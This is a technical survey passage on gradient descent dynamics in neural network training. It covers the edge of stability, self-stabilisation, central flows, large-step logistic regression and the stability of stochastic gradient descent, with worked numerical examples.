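Why sharpness rises in ordinary networks is still an open question. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the main theories of the edge of stability assume this rise without explaining what causes it. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that sharpness rises in one small model. It increases at every step until it exceeds 2/η, if training begins from certain weights and the step size η is at least 0.9.

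### Why the iterates stay bounded

One possible reason is that the loss grows more slowly than a parabola away from its minima. Ahn and colleagues illustrate this with two tiny networks trained to output 0 for the input 1. Their losses are (θ₁θ₂)² and (θ₁ tanh θ₂)², which are almost identical near θ₂ = 0. But when gradient descent starts at (13, 0.01) with η = 2/150, it diverges on the first loss and converges on the second, to a minimum with sharpness close to the threshold of 150. Because tanh levels off for large inputs, the gradient in the θ₂ direction is too weak far from the valley to make the iterates diverge.

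In such cases the gradient descent map sends a bounded region into itself, like the interval that trapped the iterates for Nar and Sastry's polynomial. Ahn and colleagues also trained three versions of the CIFAR-10 network with η = 2/30. The versions with tanh and ReLU activations converged, but the one without activations diverged.

Levelling off cannot be the whole explanation, because ReLU does not level off for large inputs and deep linear networks can also train at the edge of stability. A bounded region also does not explain why the sharpness returns to 2/η in particular.

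### Self-stabilisation

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, answered this question with the third derivative of the loss. Let θ̄ be a point on the floor of a valley, S its sharpness and u the top eigenvector, with length 1. When the weights are displaced by x along u, the gradient is approximately

∇L(θ̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The term xSu points back across the valley and causes the oscillation. The last term comes from the third derivative and contains ∇S, the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. Because x is squared, this term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so every step also moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness, by ½ηx²‖∇S‖. This is why two weights with a fixed product become steadily more balanced as they oscillate.

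Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. To a first approximation, one step changes x and y to

x → −(1 + ηy)x,
y → y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how fast gradient flow would raise the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it.

For the loss ½(20 + y)x² − y and η = 0.1, both rules are exact, with α = β = 1. The curvature across the valley is 20 + y, and the threshold is 20. The following run starts at x = 0.1 and y = 0.

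| Step | Size of oscillation | Curvature across the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 21.9 |
| 25 | 1.52 | 22.2 |
| 30 | 3.88 | 21.3 |
| 32 | 4.64 | 19.8 |
| 35 | 3.12 | 17.2 |
| 40 | 0.44 | 16.7 |

At first the oscillation is tiny, and the curvature rises by about 0.1 per step. Once the curvature is above 20, the oscillation grows, slowly at first and then quickly. When its size passes √2, the term ½βx² is larger than α and the curvature starts to fall. The curvature drops below 20 at step 32, and the oscillation then shrinks. By step 40 the oscillation is too small to keep the curvature from rising, and the cycle repeats.

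The growth and the decline balance when |x| = √(2α/β) and y = 0. In a continuous version of the equations, x and y circle this point on a closed curve, like predator and prey numbers in a classic model from ecology. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles shrank after the first few, and the size of the oscillation settled near √(2α/β).

Training can still make progress, because only movement that would raise the sharpness is blocked. Damian and colleagues compare gradient descent with a constrained path that, after each gradient step, returns to the nearest point where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along the top eigenvector. The loss falls steadily on this path. At distance x from the path, the loss of the actual iterates is higher by about x²/η, because the curvature is 2/η. This extra loss produces the spikes, but it stays bounded, so the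 training loss still falls in the long run.

The theorem shows that these equations predict the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path with small errors for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps. It assumes that the sharpness keeps tending to rise along the path, that the second eigenvalue stays clearly below the threshold, and that the higher derivatives are well behaved. It does not prove that training converges.

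Damian and colleagues trained a fully connected and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a small Transformer on film reviews. Gradient descent stayed near the constrained path throughout training, while gradient flow moved steadily away from it. Some other runs, especially those with logistic loss, violated the condition on the fourth derivative, and predicting them required more general equations.

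### Averaging out the oscillation

In most networks, more than one eigenvalue eventually reaches 2/η. The weights then oscillate in several directions at once, and the oscillations affect one another, often chaotically. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) avoids tracking each oscillation by describing only the average position of the weights over short stretches of training.

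With a single eigenvalue at the threshold, the displacement x averages to zero, but x² has a positive average σ². Averaging the gradient formula above gives a continuous path, the central flow:

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

The sharpness is observed to stay at 2/η, which requires σ² = 2α/β. This value is the square of the balanced oscillation size found by Damian and colleagues. The central flow then equals gradient flow with the part of the motion along ∇S removed.

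Suppose −∇L has a component of 2 in the direction of rising sharpness and a component of 1 perpendicular to it. Gradient flow would lower the loss at a rate of η(2² + 1²) = 5η. The central flow keeps only the perpendicular component, so it lowers the loss at a rate of η. In general, the central flow never raises the loss, and it never lowers it faster than gradient flow would from the same point.

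When several eigenvalues are at the threshold 2/η, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ². Three requirements determine this matrix: no eigenvalue rises above 2/η, the oscillation involves only directions whose eigenvalue is at 2/η, and no variance is negative. If gradient flow on its own would lower one of these eigenvalues, the eigenvalue drops below 2/η and training leaves the edge of stability in that direction.

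In this description, the step size η sets both the speed of the flow and the region in which it can move. A larger step size makes the flow faster but confines it to flatter parts of the weight space.

The paper's detailed example is a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, trained on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The largest eigenvalue reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900, and the second reached it at about step 3,600. Gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but kept moving further from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the oscillation in each direction, even with three eigenvalues at the threshold.

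Cohen and colleagues report similar agreement for six architectures, three trained on images and three on a sorting task. They show the accuracy in plots rather than as a single error figure. The prediction gets worse as the step size grows, and it is less reliable for cross-entropy loss and for networks with ReLU units. At very large step sizes, gradient descent sometimes diverges in the middle of training, which the central flow never does. Computing the flow takes so much computation that they could test it only on small networks and data sets.

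Their derivation is not a proof. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the central flow by perturbation theory, assuming that the valley is steep, and includes the case where several eigenvalues are at the threshold. Other continuous models keep more detail about the oscillation. *Edge Flow* (2026), for example, follows the midpoint between consecutive iterates and averages the gradient over the two sides of the valley.

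*Rod Flow* (2026) compares its model with the central flow on the loss √(1 + x²y²), whose minima lie on the axes and get sharper farther from the origin. Gradient descent that starts near a minimum that is too sharp bounces until the sharpness has fallen to 2/η. The Rod Flow model tracks this closely, whereas the central flow moves along the boundary of the stable region. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) works out how the two models are related.

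### The path and the final minimum

The earlier theorem by Ahn and colleagues applies the 2/η limit only to the sharpness of the minimum where training ends. At the edge of stability, the weights repeatedly pass through points where the sharpness is above 2/η.

Stability alone cannot explain why the sharpness is observed to hover near 2/η during training, because a minimum with sharpness far below that threshold is just as stable. The hovering also requires progressive sharpening, which raises the sharpness again whenever the oscillation has died down. In the two-weight problem, progressive sharpening is absent near the minima, and the sharpness often ended far below 2/η. The sharpness of image classifiers can also end far below 2/η at very large step sizes, as in the scattered results of Liang and Montúfar.

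In 2018, Lei Wu, Chao Ma and Weinan E noticed that networks trained with full-batch gradient descent ended with a sharpness of about 2/η, although stability required only that it be no higher. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to progressive sharpening in 2021. Zhu and colleagues built their four-weight example to reproduce this behaviour.

Lowering η late in training immediately raises the limit on the sharpness of the final minimum, but the sharpness itself rises only if something pushes it up. In the equations above, this push is α = −∇L·∇S, which disappears as the gradient of the loss approaches zero. In the run where η was cut from 2/200 to 2/300, the loss was still falling, and the sharpness rose to the new limit. If the cut comes very close to a minimum, little push remains, which may be why the larger initial step size often still controlled the final sharpness in the experiments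 by Gilmer and colleagues mentioned earlier.

### Near the flattest minima

For the last part of training, when the weights are already near a set of global minima, MacDonald and Vidal proved what the theories above derive approximately. They describe the weights by a point p on the set of minima, a coordinate z for the displacement along the top eigenvector, and further coordinates for the remaining directions across the set. Let λ(p) be the sharpness at p. After a suitable change of coordinates, one step of gradient descent becomes

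p → p − ζz²∇λ(p),
z → (1 − ηλ(p))z + z³,

apart from smaller terms, where ζ is positive near the flattest minima. The displacements in the remaining directions shrink at every step. Such a simplified version of a map is called a normal form. The first line is gradient descent on the sharpness along the set of minima, with a step size proportional to z². The second line describes the oscillation across the set.

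Let λ* be the sharpness of the flattest minima. The three outcomes described at the beginning follow from these two lines:

- If η is below 2/λ*, the drift brings the weights to stable minima, where z shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. The remaining steps along the set add up to a finite distance and generally stop short of a flattest minimum.
- If η equals 2/λ*, |z| shrinks only like 1/√(2t) after t steps. The steps along the set are then proportional to 1/t, and because the sum of 1/t grows without limit, the drift continues all the way to a flattest minimum.
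- If η is slightly above 2/λ*, |z| approaches √(ηλ* − 2) and the drift no longer fades, so the final oscillation is centred on a flattest minimum.

The theorem applies to least-squares problems with any number of training examples, while an earlier version covered only one equation. It makes four assumptions. First, the equations for an exact fit must be solvable and independent, so that the minima form a smooth set. Second, the largest Hessian eigenvalue (the sharpness) must be distinct from the second largest on part of that set. Third, the flattest minima must themselves form a smooth set, and the sharpness must rise at least quadratically away from it. Weights displaced from this set along the top eigenvector must also stay on the same line under gradient descent. Fourth, a combination of third and fourth derivatives must be positive at the flattest minima, so that small oscillations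 don't grow without limit, and must not change to first order along the set of minima.

MacDonald and Vidal verified all of this for products of matrices in cases where no hidden layer is narrower than the output and the target has full rank and a single largest singular value. In simulations with three 2 × 2 matrices, five runs in each of the three cases behaved as predicted.

Nobody has verified the theorem's assumptions for image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 network above has enough weights, with about 657,000 for 50,000 equations (ten outputs for each of 5,000 images). But the theorem applies only when gradient descent starts close to the flattest minima. MacDonald and Vidal do not believe that it explains progressive sharpening or the edge of stability, except at the very end of training.

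### The lowest possible sharpness

In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues looked for the largest steps with which gradient descent still converges. Their method chooses η anew at each step. It doubles a trial value as long as the new loss stays below a limit based on earlier losses, and halves it if the loss would exceed that limit. The limit can be higher than the current loss, so the loss may rise for a while. On 5,000 training images, the product of step size and sharpness was often above 2 from the start, so training began at the edge of stability without a phase of progressive sharpening.

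In many runs the sharpness fell to exactly 2/K, where K is the number of classes. This is the lowest sharpness possible for squared error averaged over K outputs if the last layer adds a trainable bias to each output, and it equals 0.2 for ten classes. The second derivative with respect to each bias is 2/K at all weights, and the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is never smaller than any of its diagonal entries. Every minimum would therefore be unstable at a fixed step size above K.

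The points with this sharpness were poor solutions. When a run reached 2/K within the first 100 steps or so, its accuracy stayed at chance. With ten classes, the loss did not fall below 0.09, the value for a network that outputs 0.1 for every class. The gradients in the hidden layers dropped to around 10⁻⁴, and in at least one layer more than 95% of the units had outputs close to zero. The Hessian had both negative and positive eigenvalues, so these points were nearly stationary saddles, not minima.

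Such points cannot classify images, because a ReLU network that distinguishes between its training images always has sharpness above 2/K. Let h be the vector of outputs of the last hidden layer. For each class, the part of the Hessian that belongs to the output weights and the bias is 2/K times the average of the matrix (h, 1)(h, 1)ᵀ over the training images. The diagonal entry for the bias in this averaged matrix is 1, so the largest eigenvalue is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the average of h is zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so h must then be zero for every training image, and the network gives the same output for all of them.

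In other runs, the sharpness came close to 2/K without reaching it. The sharpness of a VGG network trained on 100 classes stayed slightly above the minimum of 0.02, and the network kept learning. Galli and colleagues therefore capped the step size below K. At a step size of K, the threshold 2/η is exactly 2/K, so with a smaller step size gradient descent can remain stable in slightly sharper valleys. With the cap, runs that had stalled reached a low training loss, and accuracy on new images was often better than with a competing method that adjusts the step size using second derivatives. They acknowledge that the accuracy comparison is tentative because each run used only 5,000 training images. But the stalled runs show that pushing the sharpness as low as possible can prevent a network from learning at all.

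### Which images gain from the edge of stability

Staying at the edge of stability also changes which training examples a network learns first. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared error and η = 0.01. When the sharpness reached the threshold of 200, they split the run into two copies. One kept the same step size and stayed at the edge. They halved the step size for the other, which raised its threshold to 400, so it left the edge until its sharpness caught up. They compared the two copies at equal values of step size times number of steps.

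The experiment tracked the loss on four groups of 50 images: typical images close to the average of their class, borderline images that resemble both classes, typical images with the wrong label, and artificial outliers made by shifting typical images far away from the other class. The copy at the edge of stability reduced the loss faster on the outliers and the wrongly labelled images, while the copy that had left the edge reduced it faster on the typical and borderline images. These results are medians over five random starts.

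The reason may come from the central flow, which adds a drift towards lower sharpness S to gradient flow. This drift changes the loss ℓ of a group of images at a rate proportional to −∇ℓ·∇S, so it helps groups whose loss falls when the sharpness falls. During progressive sharpening, ∇L·∇S is negative for the loss L on the whole training set, so the drift slows learning on average, although it helps some groups at the expense of others.

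Kwag and colleagues measured how closely the gradient of each group aligned with the top eigenvector of the Hessian. When training reached the edge of stability, the alignment was almost complete for the outliers but stayed low for borderline images. They then shifted each outlier by the same distance but in its own random direction. The alignment collapsed and most of the advantage disappeared, so the images in a group have to be unusual and also pull the weights in a common direction.

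The gradient must also remain large. With cross-entropy loss, it shrinks once the network classifies an image confidently. The outliers then lost the advantage, and only the wrongly labelled images had it.

Among the ordinary training images, the rank correlation between distance from the class average and alignment was 0.39 at the edge of stability, compared with −0.11 earlier in training. Which group gains alignment depends on the data. When the task was to tell cats from dogs, the borderline images gained the most, and they were farther from their class averages than the artificial outliers were. The pattern also appeared in convolutional networks, but it weakened as the number of classes increased.

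## Loss functions that change or remove the limit

The threshold 2/η determines which minima gradient descent can settle at, but some losses have no minimum. Take two functions of a single weight. For ½(w − 1)² the curvature is 1 everywhere, so gradient descent diverges for every η above 2. The function log(1 + e^(−w)) falls towards zero as w grows but never reaches it. One update is

w → w + η/(1 + e^w),

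which always increases w. There is no minimum to jump over, so the loss falls at every step for every step size. The curvature is at most ¼, at w = 0, and fades roughly like e^(−w) as w grows. The descent lemma therefore guarantees progress only for η < 8, but larger steps work better. With η = 100, a single step from 0 reaches w = 50, where the loss is about 2 × 10⁻²².

### Separable data

This function is the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. Logistic regression uses it to train a linear classifier. Let zᵢ be the i-th input multiplied by its label, 1 or −1. The classifier with weights w is right about example i if w·zᵢ is positive, and the training loss is the average of log(1 + exp(−w·zᵢ)). The data are linearly separable if some w is right about every example. Making such a w longer always lowers the loss, so no finite w minimizes it. The margin γ is the largest number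 for which some w of length 1 satisfies w·zᵢ ≥ γ for all i. The results below assume that no input is longer than 1 and that training starts at w = 0.

With several examples the loss can rise, because a step that corrects the prediction on one example can worsen the prediction on another. Suppose the examples are z₁ = (0.2, 0.9) and z₂ = (0.2, −0.5). The direction (1, 0) has the largest margin, 0.2. Gradient descent with η = 100 gives the following run.

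| Step | First weight | Second weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 19.5 | −13.8 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 4.84 |
| 4 | 39.5 | 6.2 | 0.0040 |

Both examples push the first weight up, so it grows at every step. They pull the second weight in opposite directions, and it oscillates until both examples are classified correctly. The loss falls steadily after step 4. With η = 4, the loss falls from the start but is still 0.53 after four steps.

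The instability ends because the sharpness falls along with the loss. If the model assigns probability p to the wrong label for an example, that example contributes −log(1 − p) to the loss and at most p(1 − p) to the sharpness. Since p(1 − p) is never larger than −log(1 − p), the sharpness never exceeds the training loss. Once the loss is below 1/η, the sharpness is below half the stability threshold. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* that the loss falls at every step after that.

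They also proved that gradient descent gets there at any step size. Each step moves the weights along the max-margin direction by at least ηγ times the average of p. As long as the loss is above 1/η, this average is at least of order 1/η, so each step moves the weights at least a distance of order γ in that direction. The length of the weight vector is at most about η/γ, up to logarithmic factors. For η larger than the number of examples, the unstable phase therefore lasts at most on the order of η/γ² steps. After t further steps, the loss is at most about 1/(γ²ηt).

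By this estimate, a larger η lengthens the unstable phase but speeds up the stable one. For a run of T steps, the best η is proportional to γ²T, which gives a bound on the final loss of order 1/(γ⁴T²), again up to logarithmic factors. Gradient descent cannot match this rate in general if the loss never rises. Wu and colleagues showed that, under this condition, the loss on one data set with two examples is at least a constant divided by t after t steps.

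### How long the unstable phase lasts

Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, found that with two-dimensional inputs the unstable phase does not lengthen with η at all, once η is large enough. The region where the loss is below 1/(8η) widens along the max-margin direction. To keep missing this region, gradient descent has to jump across it, and the jumps must get longer as the region widens. Each jump increases the component of w along the max-margin direction by at least a fraction γ². The first step already makes this component proportional to η, and its upper limit is proportional to η too, so the number of jumps does not depend on η. The whole phase lasts at most on the order of

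n/γ + log(1/γ)/γ²

steps for n examples. Crawshaw and Liu constructed data sets that need nearly this many. On 256 MNIST images, which have far more than two dimensions, the unstable phase did not lengthen either as they raised η exponentially. They conjectured that this holds in any dimension.

Two papers from October 2026 answered the question for higher dimensions. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that the unstable phase lasts at most on the order of (log η)^p steps, where p depends only on the margin and the number of dimensions that the data span. With η = 1/ε, gradient descent therefore reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε). They also noted that no unstable phase occurs when γ is at least 1/√2. No two of the vectors zᵢ are then more than 90 degrees apart,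 so a gradient step that lowers the loss on one example never raises it on another.

Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, found the exact order of growth and disproved the conjecture. For n examples in d dimensions and a small enough fixed margin, the longest possible unstable phase is of order

(log η)^k, with k = min(n − 2, d − 2).

It is bounded if n or d is 2 and grows without limit if both are at least 3. The growth comes from examples that the model already classifies very confidently. Such an example contributes almost nothing to the current update, but the updates for other examples can slowly move the model back towards misclassifying it, and it then affects the updates again. In the hardest data sets this happens on the order of log η times, and each further interacting example multiplies this number by another log η.

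The unstable phase lengthens only slowly as the step size η increases, so η can be very large. For k ≥ 1, Wen and colleagues set η = exp(aT^(1/k)), where a is a small constant, and after T steps the loss is at most (C/T)·exp(−aT^(1/k)). With three examples, k = 1 and the loss falls exponentially with the number of steps.

Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, proved that for each separable data set with two or more classes, a fixed number of steps brings the loss below any chosen ε, provided that η is large enough. The number of steps depends on neither η nor ε.

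Their proof divides the weights by η. As η grows, the probabilities in the update approach 0 or 1, and gradient descent becomes a version of the perceptron, a classifier from the 1950s that corrects its weights only for the examples it misclassifies. The perceptron classifies separable data perfectly after finitely many corrections, and gradient descent with a large η follows the same path. In the two-example data set above, the perceptron's weights are (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, −0.15), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.05), the last of which classifies both examples correctly. Gradient descent with η = 1,000 also takes four steps, reaching a loss of about 6.5 × 10⁻²⁵.

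The two results are compatible because the worst-case data set in Wen and colleagues' result can change with η. For any fixed data set, the unstable phase stops lengthening once the step size η is large enough, but that threshold depends on how close the perceptron comes to a tie between classes. Musat and Boumal showed that in three or more dimensions, the number of examples and the margin do not determine that threshold.

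### The direction of the weights

A tiny loss does not mean that the weights point in the max-margin direction. They approach it in the limit, but Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, showed that large steps can leave a lasting deviation. Their introductory example is the loss e^(−x)y², with the updates

x → x + ηe^(−x)y²,
y → (1 − 2ηe^(−x))y.

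The minima lie on the x-axis and have sharpness 2e^(−x), which is below 2/η when x is greater than log η. In that region, y shrinks. When x is less than log η, y changes sign at every step and grows. This growth increases x, which lowers the curvature, so this is another case of self-stabilisation.

In logistic regression, the direction with the largest margin replaces the x-axis, and the loss itself also drives the weights along it. As the curvature across this direction fades, so does the force that removes any deviation from it. The deviation first shrinks by a fixed factor per step and later only like a power of 1/t. In some data sets, the examples closest to the decision boundary leave some directions unconstrained, and the curvature in those directions fades so fast that part of the deviation never disappears. This part matters less and less only because the weight vector keeps growing.

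In a simulation with such data, larger steps amplified this deviation during the unstable phase and left the weights at a larger angle to the max-margin direction. With other data or starting points, increasing η can have the opposite effect. The theorems of Tarmoun and colleagues assume mirror-symmetric data and step sizes that are large enough to cause oscillation but small enough that the weights stay near the max-margin line.

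### Data that no classifier separates

If no linear classifier classifies every example correctly, making w longer eventually raises the loss. A finite minimum then exists, and the stability threshold applies again. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* with a dataset of n − 1 copies of one example and one more copy with the opposite label. For inputs of length 1, the sharpness at the minimum is (n − 1)/n².

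With n = 4 and a single weight, the minimum is at log 3, about 1.10, and its sharpness is 3/16. The limit on η is therefore 32/3, about 10.7, which is somewhat above the descent lemma's limit of 8. At η = 12, gradient descent from 0 ends up alternating between about 0.40 and 2.22. With n = 100, the minimum is stable up to about η = 202, so the gap between the two limits is far wider. Meng and colleagues also saw cycles on real data sets. The cycles appeared above the threshold, doubled in length as η grew, and then gave way to chaos.

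Gradient descent on the logistic loss can fail to reach a stable minimum from some starts, even though the loss is convex. With a single weight, all starts converge if the step size η is at most 1/λ, where λ is the sharpness at the minimum. But for any chosen multiple of 1/λ between 1 and 2, there is a data set on which some starts lead to a cycle. With more weights, such data sets exist even for multiples below 1. The constructions add a few examples with very large inputs. These examples have almost no effect until the weights enter a region where the model misclassifies them, and then they cause a large step back.

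Cycles can also occur without such outliers. In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025) required all inputs to have the same length. With one weight, gradient descent then converges from every starting point at any step size below 2/λ. In higher dimensions it can still cycle. One data set with 5,000 dimensions led to a cycle of 13 steps at η = 0.95/λ. The directions of its inputs were extremely uneven. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, the expected loss has no such cycles below 2/λ.

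### When no smoothness constant exists

For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, any step size η below 8 is safe from every starting point. A loss that depends on products of weights has no single smoothness constant for the whole space. For ½(xy − 1)², a step size can be safe only from a limited region of starting points, as the ellipse showed.

In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues replace the global constant with a local one, l, which is the largest ratio of the change in the gradient to the distance moved along the segment that the next step could cover. The loss falls when η is below 2/l. They call a sequence of step sizes large if η is always at least 1/l and exceeds 2/l at least once every N steps, for some fixed N. Their adaptive method provably drives the gradient to zero if the set of weights with a loss no higher than the initial one is bounded. The theorem does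 not cover products of weights, because their minima extend to infinity.

Two other conditions concern losses of the form F(xy) and a fixed step size. The condition of Wang and colleagues from 2023 depends on how fast F grows. Its degree of regularity is the smallest power of |s| that keeps pace with F(s) for large |s|, and a low degree counts as good regularity. The function

2 log(1 + e^(s−1)) + 2 log(1 + e^(1−s))

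grows linearly, so its degree is 1. The function (1 − s³)²/18 has degree 6, which is bad regularity. Both have their minimum at s = 1 with curvature 1, so F(xy) has the same minima with the same sharpness, x² + y², in both cases. But at s = 2 the curvature is about 0.79 for the first function and 25 for the second.

For functions in this family with degree at most 1, gradient descent provably converges from almost every start with xy between 1 and 3 and a large enough x² + y². The step size η can be as large as 4/(x² + y²), about twice the classical limit for a start near the minima, and the final sharpness is just below 2/η. Gradient descent also converges on high-degree losses at step sizes above the classical limit. Their final sharpness has the tighter limit of 1/η given earlier because their steep walls force η to be small compared with what would be stable at the minima, so the iterates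 approach a minimum from one side. From (10, 0.15) with η = 0.0079, gradient descent on the degree-6 loss ends at a sharpness of about 100, below the 1/η limit of 127.

In a small example network, the degree equals the degree of the loss multiplied by the degree of the activation. With squared error, this is 2 for ReLU and 0 for tanh. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard spread, lowers the degree to about 0. When Wang and colleagues added batch normalisation to networks with bad regularity, the sharpness again rose to 2/η.

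How the loss grows far from the minimum cannot be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues themselves added bumps to the degree-1 function, leaving it unchanged far from the minimum and very close to it, the sharpness no longer approached 2/η.

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, uses only derivatives at the minimum. A minimum of l is product-stable if

α = 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″

is positive there. This is the condition under which Chen and Bruna found cycles of period two in one variable. With the product xy in place of the single variable, the cycle does not last, because the oscillation balances the weights. Gan proved that for small enough η, gradient descent on l(xy) converges from starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. If the initial sharpness exceeds the threshold by a large enough gap, the final sharpness is approximately

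2/η − (3(l″)⁴/α)η.

Cross-entropy satisfies the condition if the label is a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which gives the loss a finite minimum. A label of ¾ gives the same loss as the data set above with three examples of one class and one of the other. For this loss, α is about 0.031 and the final sharpness is about 2/η − 0.12η.

Squared error does not satisfy the condition because its third and fourth derivatives are zero and α = 0. Gradient descent on ½(xy − 1)² still converges well above the classical limit, though often to a sharpness far below 2/η. Product-stability is therefore sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

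The degree-6 loss is product-stable, with α = 88, despite its bad regularity. Gan's theorem therefore predicts a final sharpness just below the stability threshold, 2/η, when training starts with xy close to 1. Wang and colleagues proved an upper limit of 1/η for starts with xy above √2. The two results are compatible because the final sharpness for this loss depends on the starting point.

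## Mini-batches, momentum and adaptive step sizes

Computing the gradient over a whole data set is slow, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a random part of the data that changes at every step. At an interpolating solution, which fits every label exactly, the gradient of each example's loss is zero. No batch moves the weights, so the minimum is a fixed point of SGD too. But the curvature around the minimum differs from batch to batch, so the factor by which a step multiplies a small displacement from the minimum also differs.

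### Two samples with curvatures 1 and 9

Suppose a model has a single weight θ and two samples with losses ½θ² and (9/2)θ², both minimized at θ = 0. The average loss has curvature 5, so full-batch gradient descent is stable for step sizes η below 0.4. At each step, SGD with one sample per batch picks each sample with probability ½ and multiplies θ by 1 − η or 1 − 9η.

One way to judge stability is to average θ² over all possible sequences of samples. Each step multiplies this mean square by

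½(1 − η)² + ½(1 − 9η)² = (1 − 5η)² + 16η²,

where 16 is the variance of the curvature. The result is below 1 only if η < 10/41, or about 0.244. The variance always adds to the full-batch term (1 − 5η)², so random batches can only lower this limit.

We can also follow a single run. Over many steps it draws the two samples about equally often, and one draw of each multiplies θ by (1 − η)(1 − 9η). The iterates converge to 0 almost surely if this product lies strictly between −1 and 1, which holds for η below about 0.262 and for η between about 0.850 and 1.111.

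| Step size η | Full-batch multiplier | Mean-square factor per step | Typical factor per step in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.26 | −0.3 | 1.17 | 0.996 |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.69 | 1.09 |
| 0.9 | −3.5 | 25.2 | 0.84 |

At η = 0.26, SGD converges almost surely, but the mean squared distance from the minimum grows by 17% per step because rare runs that draw the steep sample unusually often dominate the mean. Convergence is also very slow. After 1,000 steps, the typical error has shrunk to about 1.5% of its initial size, but about a third of runs are still farther from the minimum than when they started.

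At η = 0.3, full-batch descent converges and SGD almost surely diverges. At η = 0.9, full-batch descent diverges because it multiplies the error by −3.5 at every step. SGD multiplies the error by 0.1 or −7.1 with equal probability, and it almost surely converges because the product of the two magnitudes is 0.71, which is less than 1. The error can still grow very large along the way, since five factors of −7.1 in a row enlarge it about 18,000 times.

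### Competing definitions of stability

Researchers have used both calculations to define stability. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two samples whose multipliers are 0 and −2. Almost every run soon draws the first sample and lands exactly on the minimum, yet the mean squared distance from the minimum doubles at every step. The paper associates mean-square stability with wild fluctuations and almost-sure stability with typical behaviour.

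*Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability* (2026) uses a third definition of stability, which requires the expected loss to fall at the next step, given the current weights. In the two-sample example the loss is proportional to θ², so this definition gives the same limit as the mean-square definition.

The almost-sure criterion generalises to many weights through the Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run average, per step, of the logarithm of the factor by which SGD multiplies a small error. In the two-sample example it is ½ log|(1 − η)(1 − 9η)|, which is about −0.004 at η = 0.26 and −0.17 at η = 0.9. With many weights, each batch multiplies the error by a matrix. The order of the matrices matters, and the exponent usually has no simple formula.

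*Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning* (Chemnitz and Engel, 2025) proves that the sign of this exponent determines which global minima SGD can reach. As with full-batch descent, Chemnitz and Engel measure stability only in directions that leave the set of minima. If the exponent at θ* is negative, then for every neighbourhood of θ*, SGD has a positive probability of converging to a minimum in it. If the exponent is positive, θ* has a neighbourhood in which SGD almost surely never converges to a minimum.

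The theorem covers regression with one output and one example per batch. It assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, that the update for each example is non-singular, and that the gradients of the network's output at the training inputs are linearly independent at every exact solution. It also excludes some special minima, such as those where the curvature of a single example is exactly 1/η. The two-sample example illustrates the criterion but not the theorem, because two gradients cannot be linearly independent with only one weight. The theorem does not extend to ordinary cross-entropy training, where no finite weights reach zero loss.

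Mean-square stability is the stricter requirement because the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average. A minimum that is stable in mean square therefore never has a positive exponent, but a minimum can have a negative exponent and still be unstable in mean square. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) also links stability to a negative exponent, but defines stability using probabilities instead of averages.

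The exponent is the right criterion for whether SGD can reach a minimum at all, but the probability of reaching it can be positive and still tiny. In a real network, a large excursion carries the weights out of the region where the linear approximation holds, and training may then end somewhere else. Mean-square instability is a warning of such excursions and is far easier to calculate than the exponent. Chemnitz and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent is hard to use for a concrete network beyond local stability.

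### Leaving a minimum when the batches shrink

The mean-square definition comes from Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*. They describe a minimum by two numbers: its sharpness a and its non-uniformity s, which for a single weight is the standard deviation of the curvature across the examples. For batches of B examples from a much larger data set, their simplified conditions are

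a ≤ 2/η and s ≤ √B/η.

In the two-sample example s is 4, so the second condition gives η ≤ 0.25, close to the exact 0.244.

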